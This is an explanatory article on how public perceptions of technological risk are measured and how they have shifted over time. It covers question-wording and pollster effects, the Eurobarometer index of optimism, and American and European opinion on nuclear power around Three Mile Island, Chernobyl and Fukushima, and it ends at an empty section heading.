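# How public risk perceptions of new technologies shift over decades

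## How risk perception is measured over time

Risk perception is people's judgement of how dangerous something is. It differs from measured danger, such as the number of deaths a power source causes per unit of electricity, and from experts' estimates. The American psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perception of risk* (1987) that regulators need to understand how lay people think about hazards, because well-meant policies may otherwise fail. Pollsters have asked the public about the risks of nuclear power, genetically modified (GM) food, nanotechnology (engineering matter at the scale of atoms and molecules), embryonic stem cells and artificial intelligence, in some cases for more than forty years.

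Lay people use the word "danger" more broadly than engineers do. Gaskell, Allum and colleagues (2004), in *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception*, ran group discussions about biotechnology in ten European countries. Participants rarely spoke of risk in the scientific sense, as the probability of harm. Instead they spoke of dangers, which for them included moral and political worries. Someone who tells an interviewer that a technology is "risky" may be thinking of poisoned food or of companies that nobody controls.

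### Risky and worth having

People can think a technology is dangerous and still want it. Gaskell and colleagues note that people in many countries worried that mobile phones might damage the brain, especially in children, but phone use rose every year because phones were useful.

GM food had no such advantage. The same researchers took the 1999 round of the Eurobarometer, the European Commission's regular opinion survey, and sorted people by their answers to two statements, that GM food will bring benefits to many people and that it poses no risk to future generations. Among those who took a side on both, 62% saw risk and no benefit, and only 17% of them wanted the development of GM food encouraged. Another 18% saw both benefit and risk, and 52% of these people wanted it encouraged all the same. Support reached 81% among the 14% who saw benefit without risk. (The last 6% saw neither.)

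Perceived risk reduced support for GM food, but seeing no benefit reduced it more. Among people who saw a benefit, 81% of those who saw no risk supported GM food, compared with 52% of those who saw one. Among people who saw a risk, support was 52% for those who also saw a benefit and 17% for those who did not. Gaskell and colleagues also found that opinions about risk made less difference to people who saw no benefit. On a four-point scale of support, the gap between those who saw the least risk and those who saw the most was about 0.7 points among people convinced of the benefits and about 0.3 among people who saw none. They tentatively suggest that many Europeans saw no use for GM food and so never weighed its dangers.

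Attitudes toward a technology may also shape how risky it seems. In Slovic's later work, people often start by liking or disliking something and then judge its risk to fit. Gaskell's *Agricultural Biotech And Public Attitudes In The EU* found that, across seven uses of biotechnology, from genetic tests to GM food, the less useful people thought an application was, the riskier they thought it. That pattern is compatible with influence in either direction. When reading a trend, it helps to distinguish whether people think a technology is dangerous, whether they think it is useful, and whether they think it should go ahead. Many polls ask only one of these questions, and support can rise without any fall in perceived risk.

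Two qualities of a hazard explain much of why some technologies frighten people more than their accident records suggest. The first is dread, the feeling that a hazard is uncontrollable, catastrophic and imposed, which strongly predicts how risky people judge the hazard to be. Psychologists call the second quality "unknown", meaning that the hazard seems new, people cannot observe it, and its harm may appear only much later. In 1985, before GM food became a public controversy, Slovic and two colleagues reported that people rated DNA technology high on "unknown" and moderately high on dread.

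### Separate samples and panels

Pollsters track changes in opinion with trend questions, which repeat the same wording over the years so that readers can compare the answers. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* advises keeping these questions in a similar place in the questionnaire too, because earlier questions can affect the answers. In a December 2008 experiment, 78% of people said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country. When the same question came straight after one about President George W. Bush's performance, 88% did. A pollster who moved the question between years could have reported a ten-point rise in dissatisfaction even if opinion had not changed.

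Most long-running surveys of risk perception question a new sample of people from the same population each time. The results show how the average changed, but not which people changed their minds. If 50% of a country calls nuclear power safe in one year and 50% does five years later, it could be that nobody changed their mind, or that 15% of the population lost confidence while another 15% gained it.

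A panel study interviews the same people more than once, so it can show which individuals changed their minds. If 150 out of 1,000 panel members went from "safe" to "unsafe", the researcher can look up who they are and how they differ from the rest. But members drop out and the pollster recruits new ones, so after some years the panel is not quite the same set of people. Neither a panel nor a survey that draws a new sample each time can establish a cause by itself. A fall in support after an accident is good evidence that the accident mattered if one survey was taken shortly before it and another shortly after. If the surveys were five years apart, many other events could explain the fall.

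### What can move a number when opinion stands still

The most familiar source of error is sampling error, the difference between a sample and the whole population that arises by chance. Pollsters express it as a margin of error, the range within which the true answer probably lies. Kennedy and Atske (2026) call this "wiggle room" in *How precise are polls really?* For a simple random sample of n people, of whom a share p gives some answer, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 1,000 people and an even split, the margin is about 3 percentage points. The margin on a change between two such polls is larger, about 4.4 points, because both polls have sampling error. A rise from 50% to 53% between two polls of 1,000 people may therefore be due to chance alone.

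Gigafact's *Do most election polls have a higher margin of error* cites a 2016 study of 4,221 late-campaign election polls, which put the real historical margin at 6 to 7 points instead of the 3 that pollsters usually quote. The extra error comes from things the margin-of-error formula leaves out, such as people the pollster can't reach. Researchers can check election polls against the results, but they have no vote to check a survey of how many people fear nanotechnology. They can still measure trends if the error stays the same from year to year, because it cancels out when they subtract one year's figure from another's.

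When two readings come from different pollsters, the change between them includes any pollster effect, which is a lasting difference between the pollsters' results caused by wording, answer options or sampling rather than opinion. *Ideology as a Diagnostic, Part III*, a 2005 post on the blog Mystery Pollster, describes one likely source. When American interviewers asked people to place themselves politically, those working for CBS and the New York Times read the options from liberal to conservative, Pew's read them from conservative to liberal, and Gallup and Harris rotated the order. People without firm views sometimes choose the last option they hear over the telephone, so the order alone may separate the pollsters' results, though only a controlled experiment could confirm this.

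Pollsters test the effect of wording by giving random halves of a sample different versions of a question. In 2005 Pew Research Center found 51% in favour of letting doctors "give terminally ill patients the means to end their lives" and 44% in favour of letting them "assist terminally ill patients in committing suicide". Because the two halves differed only by chance, the wording is the likely explanation for the seven-point gap.

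A single survey series can have the same fault if its interview method changes. The European Commission's *European citizens' knowledge and attitudes towards science and technology* (2025) compares interviews from autumn 2024 with a round from 2021, when the pandemic had led pollsters in some countries to interview online. Ten EU countries and the United Kingdom used completely different methods in the two rounds, and the Commission warns readers to treat the changes with caution. The share of people expecting a positive effect from biotechnology fell most in Estonia, Portugal, Lithuania and Luxembourg, by 13 to 16 points. For nanotechnology, the largest falls were in Lithuania, Portugal, Estonia and Latvia, by 15 to 17 points. All five countries had changed method completely. Some of the decline may be real, but it is unlikely that opinion would happen to fall most in countries where the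 interviewing had changed.

"Don't know" answers cause a subtler problem, because their number depends heavily on whether the pollster allows for them. When Pew moved its polls online, roughly between 2014 and 2020, its trends shifted more on questions where people used to volunteer "don't know" over the telephone. In iMediaEthics' *What Pew's Defense of Polling Accuracy Tells Us*, a critic of issue polling argues that most pollsters force a choice on people who have never thought about the subject. The critic says this manufactures opinions that flip with small changes of wording and leads pollsters to contradict one another.

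The criticism has some merit for new technologies. When Gaskell and his team prepared the 2010 survey behind the European Commission's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010*, they expected few people to know of synthetic biology, the attempt to build new organisms from scratch. The survey found that 83% had never heard of it. The researchers wrote that it made little sense to ask whether people support an unknown technology, so they first asked what people would want to know about it before a referendum. Possible risks came first, with 73%, ahead of claimed benefits, with 61%. But the team also asked whether synthetic biology should be approved, and most people gave an answer.

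The last source of movement is cohort replacement, a real change in public opinion that happens without anyone changing their mind. As older people die and younger ones enter the surveys, the average drifts towards the views of the young. Suppose 30% of the oldest generation favours a technology, 60% of the youngest does, and the young replace 1.5% of the adult population each year. Support then climbs by about 0.45 points a year, or 4.5 points in a decade. This drift is hard to see between two polls, and over twenty years it can easily be mistaken for persuasion. A sudden event or a recession can also mask it by pushing opinion the other way.

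### The index of optimism

Since 1991 Eurobarometer interviewers have asked Europeans whether particular technologies will improve our way of life in the next 20 years, will have no effect, or will make things worse. They accept "don't know" as an answer but do not offer it. To follow the results over time, Gaskell and his team boiled them down to an index of optimism, which is the percentage of optimists minus the percentage of pessimists, divided by the percentage of people who gave any opinion (including "no effect"), times 100:

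index = 100 × (positive − negative) / (positive + no effect + negative)

A score of 100 means that everyone with an opinion is an optimist, and −100 means that they are all pessimists. For nuclear energy in 2010, the score is (39 − 39) / (39 + 10 + 39), which is 0. For biotechnology it is (53 − 20) / (53 + 7 + 20), or 33/80, which gives 41. For nanotechnology it is (41 − 10) / (41 + 9 + 10), or 31/60, which gives 52. The figures below cover the 27 countries then in the EU.

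| Technology, 2010 | Positive | No effect | Negative | Don't know | Index | Positive minus negative, everyone counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy | 39% | 10% | 39% | 13% | 0 | 0 |
| Biotechnology and genetic engineering | 53% | 7% | 20% | 20% | 41 | 33 |
| Nanotechnology | 41% | 9% | 10% | 40% | 52 | 31 |

The index leaves out the "don't knows" for good reason. Their share differs between countries, from about 5% to 35% depending on the question, so raw percentages would make a hesitant country look unenthusiastic. But leaving them out also changes the ranking in the table. Nanotechnology is 11 points ahead of biotechnology on the index, whereas biotechnology is 2 points ahead when everyone is counted, and its share of optimists is 12 points higher.

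The index also does not show how much opinion could still change. If everyone without an opinion on nanotechnology had later become a pessimist, its score would have fallen to −9, and if they had all become optimists, it would have risen to 71. For nuclear energy, the same calculation gives a range of only about −13 to 13. Only about 46% of Europeans had heard of nanotechnology before the interview, but 60% gave an opinion on it, so at least one respondent in eight judged a technology they had not heard of before.

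Leaving "don't knows" out of the index matters most when tracking a trend. If half of the "don't knows" on nanotechnology made up their minds and divided equally between optimism and pessimism, the new figures would be 51% positive, 9% no effect and 20% negative, and the index would drop from 52 to 39. A reader of the chart would think the public had become less optimistic, though nobody who held a view had changed it.

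Biotechnology followed a different pattern between 2005 and 2010, and the index alone would again mislead. According to the European Commission's 2010 report, the share of people expecting it to make things worse rose from 12% to 20%, while the share expecting no effect fell and the shares of optimists and "don't knows" held steady. If optimists are put at 53% and "don't knows" at 20% in both years, the index falls from about 51 to 41 even though the share of optimists stays the same.

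The series also changed some of its terms. "Europe" meant 12 countries in 1991, 15 from 1996, 25 in 2005 and 27 in 2010. Until 2005 half the sample heard the word "biotechnology" and the other half "genetic engineering", and in 2010 everyone heard both together. The 2024 survey has a similar question, but with "positive" and "negative" effects in place of "improve" and "make things worse", and with "very positive" as a possible answer. In 2024, 76% expected a positive effect from nanotechnology, compared with 41% who expected an improvement in 2010. Some of that gap may reflect a change in opinion, but because the question also changed, it is unsafe to say how much.

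### Does opinion follow a path?

A forecaster of opinion about AI would most like to know whether the public's view of a new technology follows a predictable path. Several paths are possible. Alarm may fade as people live with the technology and the feared disaster does not happen. An accident may sharply reduce support, which then recovers slowly or not at all. Early views may harden, so that what people first heard about a technology keeps shaping their opinion despite later evidence. People may split by party, following the politicians they trust, while the national average barely moves. Or most people may never form an opinion, in which case poll results will mainly reflect how the questions were worded.

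## Nuclear power in the United States

Nuclear power has the longest polling record of the five technologies. Since the mid-1970s, American support for it has fallen, given way to opposition, and recovered. Pollsters have mostly asked either whether the country should build more nuclear plants or whether people favour nuclear energy as one of the ways to produce electricity. The second question usually draws more support, because people can accept existing plants without wanting new ones. HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*, which draws on the Roper Center's archive of American polls, reports that in April 1986, 47% of people who opposed building more plants thought the existing ones should keep operating, while 45% wanted them shut. Answers to the two questions therefore can't be combined into one trend.

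### Before and after Three Mile Island

Most accounts agree that Americans supported nuclear power in the mid-1970s, but they differ on how many did. De Kirby and Nordhaus (2022), whose publisher is a think tank that favours nuclear power, review fifty years of research in *Nuclear Cognition* and put support at 70 to 80% until 1977. In 1976, however, the polling firm Cambridge Reports found 48% in favour of building more plants and 31% against, with a fifth of the sample taking neither side. De Kirby and Nordhaus also cite mid-1970s figures of 65% support among men and 46% among women, which average about 55%. The 70 to 80% range probably comes from questions worded more favourably to nuclear power.

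Support was already slipping by 1978. In the mid-1970s the Harris poll found three supporters for every opponent, and by October 1978 only two.

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and residents evacuated the area. Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, compared more than forty polls from the following ten months with earlier ones. Its best evidence is a question Harris asked repeatedly, on whether people favoured or opposed "the building of more nuclear power plants in the United States". Supporters led by 26 percentage points before the accident, by 1 shortly afterwards and by 19 in August. The official inquiry published its report in late October, and opponents led in two polls that autumn. By January 1980 supporters led again, by 12 points.

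Over the whole period the lead shrank by 14 points, a net shift of about 7% of adults from support to opposition. The accident's initial effect on opinion was large, but a little under half of it had faded within nine months.

People's judgement of safety barely changed in the same polls. In October 1978, 28% told Harris that nuclear plants were "not so safe", and in the week after the accident 30% did. The share calling them "very safe" fell from 26% to 21%. Resources for the Future suggests that the accident was ambiguous, because optimists could point out that nobody was hurt and that the emergency systems worked, while pessimists could attribute the outcome to luck.

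A Gallup question showed a larger shift in opinion. The share of respondents who said nuclear operations should be cut back until stricter regulations were in place rose from 40% in June 1976 to 66% in April 1979, then fell to 55% in 1980. Because the first poll was taken almost three years before the Three Mile Island accident, some of the 26-point rise may have come before it.

Wording affected poll answers at least as much as the accident did. Resources for the Future found that, across twelve questions linking new plants to a statement about safety, opposition varied by 40 points with the strength of the reassurance. Between 67% and 75% approved of a temporary halt to new plants until safety questions were answered, but only 21% to 26% objected to the government licensing more plants if it insisted on better safety standards. When pollsters offered "haven't made up their mind yet" as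 an answer, about a third of people chose it.

In *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety* (2021), Ann Bisconti, whose long-running surveys began as a nuclear industry programme, argues that the Three Mile Island accident mattered less than people assume and that support for new plants took three years to drop. In her account, Americans in 1979 were living through an energy crisis and the Iranian revolution and thought they needed the electricity, but by 1982 energy was off the public agenda. Harris polls contradict her timing, since they show support falling within weeks. Her point about need is plausible, though. Repeated polls in 1979 found that Americans named energy shortages as the country's most important problem after inflation, and only 23% wanted all nuclear plants closed.

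### Did Chernobyl change American minds?

The explosion at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986 was a far worse accident than Three Mile Island. Accounts of its effect on American opinion conflict, including two that draw on the work of Eugene Rosa, a sociologist at Washington State University. In *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* (2001), Rosa wrote that the public was ambivalent after Three Mile Island, that Chernobyl "crystallized opposition by a vast majority", and that opinion had hardly changed since. But according to *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support*, an IEEE Spectrum article on Rosa's analysis of 26 years of polls, opposition grew strongly in the early 1980s, Chernobyl had little effect, and much of the change coincided with the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe.

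The evidence that Chernobyl had a large effect on public opinion includes a poll in the Roper Center's archive, in which 62% of Americans opposed building more plants after the accident. The HuffPost article describes this as the first majority against. In Gallup's polls, support for cutting back operations rose from 55% in 1980 to 66% in June 1986. Neither comparison includes a reading from the months just before the accident, so most of the rise in opposition could have happened by 1985.

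In 1984, two years before Chernobyl, Bisconti's survey asked people to rate the safety of existing plants on a seven-point scale, and 46% gave low ratings while 35% gave high ones. In Bisconti's surveys from before and after the accident, favourability to nuclear energy dipped slightly but was higher by the autumn, and confidence in the safety of plants rose. Bisconti's explanation is that Americans learned how Soviet reactors differed from their own. In May 1986, 66% recalled hearing about such differences.

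Those readings deserve some skepticism because they come from the industry's own tracking poll, taken while the industry was testing reassuring messages on volunteers and printing them in the *Washington Post*. Still, they fit the IEEE Spectrum account, and no independent series in the record has readings from shortly before and shortly after that contradict them.

The two statements attributed to Rosa are partly compatible, because one describes where opinion ended up and the other describes when it moved. Most of the shift to opposition probably happened between 1980 and 1985, and Chernobyl then confirmed it. If Rosa's article means that the public was still undecided in early 1986, it is wrong, or at least too strong.

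It is harder to explain why opposition grew before Chernobyl. The weapons explanation is reasonable, since de Kirby and Nordhaus note that people often confuse nuclear energy with nuclear weapons. But falling oil prices and rising reactor construction costs in the same decade may also have contributed, and the polls cannot separate these causes.

Rosa had already reviewed the evidence with the sociologist Riley Dunlap in *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 1994. According to Burns's *Causes and Implications of Public Opinion on Nuclear Facilities* (2014), their review found that support had declined over thirty years, with significant moves towards opposition after both accidents. It also found that more Americans supported using nuclear energy than opposed it, although the public firmly opposed new plants.

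Kuhika Gupta and colleagues tried to avoid such differences in a 2019 article in *Energy Policy*, which combines many surveys into one long measure of the nuclear "mood". Mood measures, based on an idea that the political scientist James Stimson developed, use only the change in each question's results between the years in which pollsters repeated it. Suppose support falls from 60% to 54% on a friendly question and from 40% to 36% on a harsher one. Both have fallen by a tenth, so the combined measure does too, and the initial 20-point gap between the questions does not affect it.

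The nuclear mood measure declines through the 1970s and 1980s, so the decline is unlikely to be an artefact of one pollster's wording. The measure is much less useful for settling the argument about Chernobyl, because mood measures usually have only one value a year. A yearly average for 1986 combines four months before the accident with eight months after it, and also reflects other events that year.

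### Recovery, Fukushima and the low of 2016

Support for nuclear power hit a low in 1988 and then recovered, according to IEEE Spectrum. Its report puts support at 46 to 52% from 1999 to 2001 and treats the question about new plants as the most relevant one. Yet Rosa's article cites a national poll from March 1999 in which 26% favoured building more plants and 60% opposed it. Little happened in those years that could have moved opinion by twenty points, so the gap is probably due to differences between the polls.

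Gallup has provided a steadier guide to opinion since 1994 by asking whether people strongly or somewhat favour or oppose "the use of nuclear energy as one of the ways to provide electricity". Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S* reports 57% in favour and 37% opposed in 1994, an even split in 2001, and more supporters than opponents from 2004 to 2015, with support peaking at 62% in 2010.

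In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, where opinion shifted much further than in America. Two weeks later a majority of Americans still told Gallup that nuclear plants were safe. In a Quinnipiac poll 38% said the accident made them less likely to support new plants in the United States, and 57% said it made no difference. Such questions measure change poorly, because people who already opposed new plants can also answer "less likely". Better evidence that support held up comes from Gallup's 2012 poll, in which more than half of Democrats still favoured nuclear energy, which has happened only four times since 1994.

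Yearly surveys by Gupta and colleagues at the University of Oklahoma show a bigger fall in support. They report in Innovation News Network that more than half of respondents with an opinion supported new reactors from 2006 to 2010. After Fukushima, support dropped below half and stayed there for nearly a decade. These figures leave out everyone who picked 4, the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale. In 2022, 21% to 25% of respondents picked 4 on the questions about conventional reactors.

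The Oklahoma surveys cover the construction of reactors and Gallup's cover their use, so both results could be right. Fukushima may have immediately reduced support for new reactors without making people reject the old ones. Bisconti's safety ratings stayed high until 2014.

Support for nuclear energy in Gallup's polls fell later, from 51% in 2015 to 44% in 2016. That year 54% were opposed, the first majority against nuclear energy since the series began (Common Dreams 2016). Support dropped from 68% to 53% among Republicans and from 42% to 34% among Democrats. Gallup pointed to cheap oil and gas, which made nuclear power seem less necessary. A delayed reaction to the 2011 Fukushima accident is unlikely. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Nuclear Energy* reached the same view as Gallup by comparing support with answers to Gallup's question on how much people worry about the cost and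 availability of energy. By 2019 opinion was evenly split, at 49% each way.

The accidents changed public opinion less than their reputation suggests. Three Mile Island had the clearest effect, a net shift of about 7% of adults that lasted at least nine months and added to a decline that had already begun. Chernobyl added little that can be separated from the trend of the early 1980s. Fukushima reduced support for new reactors, but cheap gas in the years that followed makes it hard to say how much of the long slump it caused. Bisconti, who plays down the accidents' influence on opinion, accepts that they disheartened the industry and slowed its development.

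### Three polls in one spring

The American Nuclear Society's *Recent surveys confirm high levels of U.S. nuclear support* (2025) compares three polls of American support for nuclear power from the spring of 2025. Gallup found 61% in favour in March, Pew Research Center found 59% in April and May, and Bisconti found 72% in late May and early June.

The 11-point gap between the Bisconti and Gallup polls is a pollster effect with several possible sources. It is more than twice the margin of error for a difference between polls of this size, so chance does not explain it. Question wording does not explain it either, because Gallup uses the industry's own trend question.

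One reason the two polls differ is their answer options. *2025 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (Bisconti, 2025) reports 72% in favour of nuclear power and 28% opposed, with nobody counted as undecided. Gallup reports 61% in favour and 35% opposed, which leaves 4% without an opinion. Excluding that 4% raises Gallup's figure for support to about 64%, which closes less than a quarter of the gap.

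Another possible explanation is the order of the questions. In *Public Opinion on Nuclear Energy*, Bisconti (2016) pointed out that Gallup asks about nuclear energy after questions on environmental hazards, which makes people think of danger. The article appeared on the blog of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group. The explanation is plausible because opinions on nuclear energy move easily. In Bisconti's 2025 survey, opposition fell from 28% to 15% after people saw a single graph showing that American nuclear plants run at full power more of the time than other clean sources.

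The samples differ too. Gallup telephones randomly chosen numbers, while Bisconti's most recent survey drew its sample from a commercial online panel of 3.5 million people. It is unclear how much each of these differences affects the results.

Bisconti's ties to the industry also matter when interpreting its surveys. Bisconti Research's *Public Opinion and Communications about Nuclear Energy* says that the Nuclear Energy Institute set up the survey programme in 1983 to guide its communications. The programme tests which messages work best and produces advice on strengthening support. This doesn't make the figures false, and the published wording is fair. But the industry's series has shown support rising since the early 1980s, while Gallup's, which uses the same question, has gone up and down.

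The close match between Gallup and Pew is partly coincidence. Pew asks whether people favour more nuclear plants, which usually draws less support than asking about the use of nuclear energy. In Bisconti's 2025 survey, 72% favoured the use of nuclear energy and 64% agreed that the country should definitely build more plants. If the same 8-point gap applied to Gallup's respondents, about 53% of them would have backed new plants, below Pew's 59%.

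In a fourth survey, the research firm Savanta interviewed almost 24,000 people in 23 states for the Radiant Energy Group in 2024. Only 40% were in favour of nuclear power and 27% were against, while a third took neither side. Among those who did take a side, 60% were in favour, close to Gallup's 64%.

| Share in favour | Gallup (use of nuclear energy) | Pew Research Center (more plants) | Bisconti (use of nuclear energy) |
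|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 62% | | |
| 2015 | 51% | | 68% in March, 64% in September |
| 2016 | 44% | | |
| 2019 | 49% | 49% | |
| 2020 | | 43% | |
| 2023 | 55% | 57% | |
| 2024 | | 56% | 77% |
| 2025 | 61% | 59% | 72% |
| 2026 | | | 77% |

The table, which gives only some of the readings, shows that the gap between pollsters is not always a fixed amount that a reader can subtract. Bisconti's figure was 17 points above Gallup's in March 2015 and 11 points above it in spring 2025. Polls can also differ on the direction of change. Between 2015 and 2016, Gallup's figure fell by 7 points, while a University of Texas poll found support rising to 39%, with 26% opposed and 35% in between.

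### Why support has risen since 2020

Every series shows that support has grown since about 2020. Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025) shows a 16-point increase, from 43% to 59%. The gain is smaller when measured from 2019, at 10 points over six years, because support was 49% that year. In a separate series from Stanford University and Resources for the Future, reported by the American Nuclear Society, support rose from 33% in 2013 to 44% in 2024, while support for every other source of electricity stayed level or fell.

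Energy prices have the longest record of evidence as an explanation for changes in public support. Support in Gallup's polls peaked in 2010, when oil was expensive, and reached its low in 2016, during an oil glut. Gallup suggests that inflation since 2021 helped support recover. Individual responses also fit this explanation. In the *2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (Bisconti, 2026), 44% of those who called energy a very serious problem strongly favoured nuclear power, compared with 20% of everyone else.

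Energy prices are a better explanation for the start of the recent rise in support for nuclear power than for its continuation. The share of Americans who told Gallup they worried a great deal about the cost and availability of energy fell from 47% in 2022 to 35% in 2025, while support for nuclear power rose. If worry about energy were the only driver, support should have fallen.

Evidence conflicts on whether concern about climate change increases support for nuclear power. In a 2025 Pew survey, 40% of people who favored more plants gave clean or low-carbon energy as their main reason, the most common answer. In an industry survey ten years earlier, only 10% of supporters mentioned clean air, pollution or climate change, though that survey may have sorted the answers differently. Yet in each Oklahoma survey from 2006 to 2022, people who worried about climate change were less likely to support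 nuclear power. The researchers also found that, among the perceived benefits of nuclear power, reliable supply best predicted support, and climate had little or no effect.

Climate change may have given people on the political left a reason to reconsider nuclear power without winning over most of those who worry about climate change, which would reconcile these findings. Bisconti (2021), in *Support for nuclear energy grows with climate change concerns*, found that Biden and Trump voters supported nuclear energy about equally. Biden voters cared more about climate, and endorsements by Democratic leaders had helped. Such endorsements are elite cues, which people use to decide which side to take. De Kirby and Nordhaus argue that environmentalist leaders did much to turn the left against nuclear power, so elite cues may now be moving the left back toward it.

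Growing demand for electricity, above all from data centres for artificial intelligence, cannot have started the rise in support for nuclear power. Pew's figure had already reached 57% by 2023, according to America's New Majority Project's *Americans Favor the Expansion of Nuclear Power*, so 14 of the 16 points came before Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon pledged to expand nuclear power. Demand may have kept support rising, however, since 6 of the 12 points gained in Gallup's series since 2019 came between 2023 and 2025, when the companies' plans were in the news.

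Party affects how much Americans support nuclear power more than whether their support rises or falls. Pew found that between 2020 and 2025 support rose 16 points among Republicans, to 69%, and 15 points among Democrats, to 52%. Support in the two parties also rose and fell together from 2008 to 2018, even as Americans were splitting by party on climate policy. An influence on both parties, such as prices, fits that pattern better than party leadership does. Gallup, however, found that from 2023 to 2025 support rose from 62% to 74% among Republicans but stayed at 46% among Democrats. The two polls define Democrats differently, because Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it and Gallup reports independents separately.

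The gap between men's and women's support for nuclear power has grown. Men were 19 points more supportive than women in the mid-1970s and 18 points more supportive in Pew's 2018 survey (53% to 35%), but the gap had reached 30 points by 2025 (74% to 44%). Men account for much more of the recent rise in support than women do. The replacement of older generations by younger ones explains little or none of it. Republicans under 30 are 14 points less likely than those aged 65 and over to want more plants, so generational replacement would, if anything, lower Republican support.

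In March 2026, during the American military conflict with Iran, Pew Research Center's *Americans' Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026) found that 54% of Republicans and 38% of Democrats wanted the government to encourage nuclear power, up from 42% and 32% in 2022. The same month, Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) reported that 46% of Americans wanted more emphasis on nuclear power, the highest share since Gallup first asked the question in 2013. Nuclear power was the only one of six energy sources to gain support on this question since 2021, although most Americans still opposed a plant in their own area.

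Questions that mention benefits produced much higher numbers the same year. In ecoAmerica's *Americans See Nuclear, Wind, and Solar as Key to Affordable Power* (2026), a November report from an environmental group, 81% said it was important to use nuclear energy together with wind and solar to provide affordable electricity. Someone who mainly likes solar power and cheap electricity could easily say yes. The group's trend questions may be more informative, and suggest worries about health, safety and waste have generally eased since 2018.

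Fear of nuclear power persists, though. In Pew's 2025 survey, 44% of opponents gave safety as their main reason. In the 2022 Oklahoma survey, 53% of respondents rated both the risks and the benefits of nuclear energy as high, while only 20% saw high benefits and low risks.

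## Nuclear power in Europe and Japan

Few American polls were taken just before a nuclear accident. Researchers in Europe have better evidence because, after both Chernobyl and Fukushima, some re-interviewed people they had surveyed before the accident and could see who had changed their mind.

### Chernobyl

In spring 1986, wind carried radioactive fallout from Chernobyl over most of Europe. Hohenemser and Renn (1988), in *Shifting Public Perceptions of Nuclear Risk*, collected polls from ten European countries and the United States on whether people favoured or opposed further development of nuclear power in their own country. The polls were taken just before the accident, just after it and a year later. Opposition rose in every country, by about 30 percentage points in Finland and Greece, 12 in France and 6 in the United States. In Yugoslavia it rose from 42% to 78% within three months.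 By 1987 opposition had fallen in all eleven countries, but it was still higher than before the accident in each one, and almost half of the increase remained.

Countries that received more fallout turned further against nuclear power. Hohenemser and Renn compared the rise in opposition with the average radiation dose each resident would receive from the fallout over fifty years. The correlation was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match, and a year later it was still 0.79. The dose was 1.9 millisieverts in Austria, 0.95 in West Germany and 0.004 in the United States. Nobody can feel doses this small, so people must have relied on what they heard. Hohenemser and Renn conclude that most people judged their exposure fairly well. Government warnings may also have contributed, since opposition rose more in countries that did more to limit exposure, for example by restricting milk, but the polls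 can't show whether the warnings caused the alarm or responded to it.

Greece received about half of West Germany's radiation dose from Chernobyl, yet its rise in opposition was among the largest. Before the accident, up to 30% of Greeks and Yugoslavs had answered "don't know" when asked about nuclear power. Hohenemser and Renn draw on research on Three Mile Island to argue that undecided people who turn against nuclear power after an accident tend to stay against it, while supporters who waver often return to their old view. This fits Yugoslavia, where 24 of the 36 points of new opposition remained after a year. But in Finland, where fewer than 5% had been undecided, the initial reaction was as strong as in Greece. Having many undecided people may make a shift last longer, but a large shift can happen without them.

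In March 1986, just before the Chernobyl accident, 34% of Britons wanted more nuclear power generation and 53% wanted either no further stations or the closure of existing ones, according to Renn's *Public responses to Chernobyl*. In May the figures were 18% and 75%. The polls were only two months apart, so the accident is by far the most likely cause of the change. Support for West Germany's nuclear programme fell from 52% to 29%, then recovered by nearly 10 points within a year. The effect of Chernobyl is harder to judge there because the 52% figure is from 1982, and some of the fall may have happened before the accident, as it did in America.

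Attitudes can partly recover after an accident and then worsen again. Verplanken (1989), in *Beliefs, Attitudes, and Intentions toward Nuclear Energy before and after Chernobyl*, followed the same Dutch people before and after the accident. Their attitudes partly recovered within months, but by the end of 1987 they were more opposed to nuclear power than ever. Over that period they thought a catastrophic accident increasingly likely, while their view of nuclear power's benefits stayed the same at first and then worsened. A poll in autumn 1986 would have made the effect of Chernobyl look temporary.

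### Germany in the weeks around Fukushima

The German Socio-Economic Panel was partway through its yearly interviews when the Fukushima accident happened on 11 March 2011. Goebel, Krekel and colleagues (2014), in *Natural Disaster, Environmental Concerns, Well-Being and Policy Action*, used this timing as a natural experiment. Of about 10,000 people who took part in both 2010 and 2011, roughly half were interviewed in 2011 before the accident and half after. The two groups were similar in age, education and other characteristics, and the researchers also had everyone's 2010 answers.

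The share of Germans who were "very concerned" about environmental protection rose by 6 to 7 points after the Fukushima accident. Worries about crime, health, jobs and the economy did not change, so the rise was not part of a general increase in worry. The measure is indirect because the question does not mention nuclear power. Infratest polls that did ask about it found that most Germans already wanted a complete phase-out before the accident, and that support rose by a similar amount, from 62% in August 2010 to 71% in March 2011. The government had extended the reactors' operating lives in September 2010, but on 30 May 2011 it announced that all of them would close by 2022.

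After the phase-out was announced, environmental concern dropped by 8 to 9 points, and by 2012 no effect of Fukushima remained. Goebel and colleagues attribute much of this drop to the phase-out. Their main evidence is a comparison with Chernobyl, after which concern, measured by the same question, rose by 10 to 12 points and stayed 4 to 10 points above its old level until 1989. Newspaper coverage faded at the same speed after both accidents, but there was no phase-out in 1986.

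Radioactive rain fell on Germany in 1986 but not in 2011, which weakens the comparison because it could explain why the earlier worry lasted longer. Concern also began to decline about six weeks after Fukushima, before the government announced the phase-out. There is better evidence for the researchers' view in how people reacted when the government permanently shut the eight oldest reactors. Concern fell about twice as much among people who lived nearest to one of those reactors as among other people. The phase-out probably calmed some Germans, but it is hard to say how much of the drop it caused.

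### Switzerland and Britain

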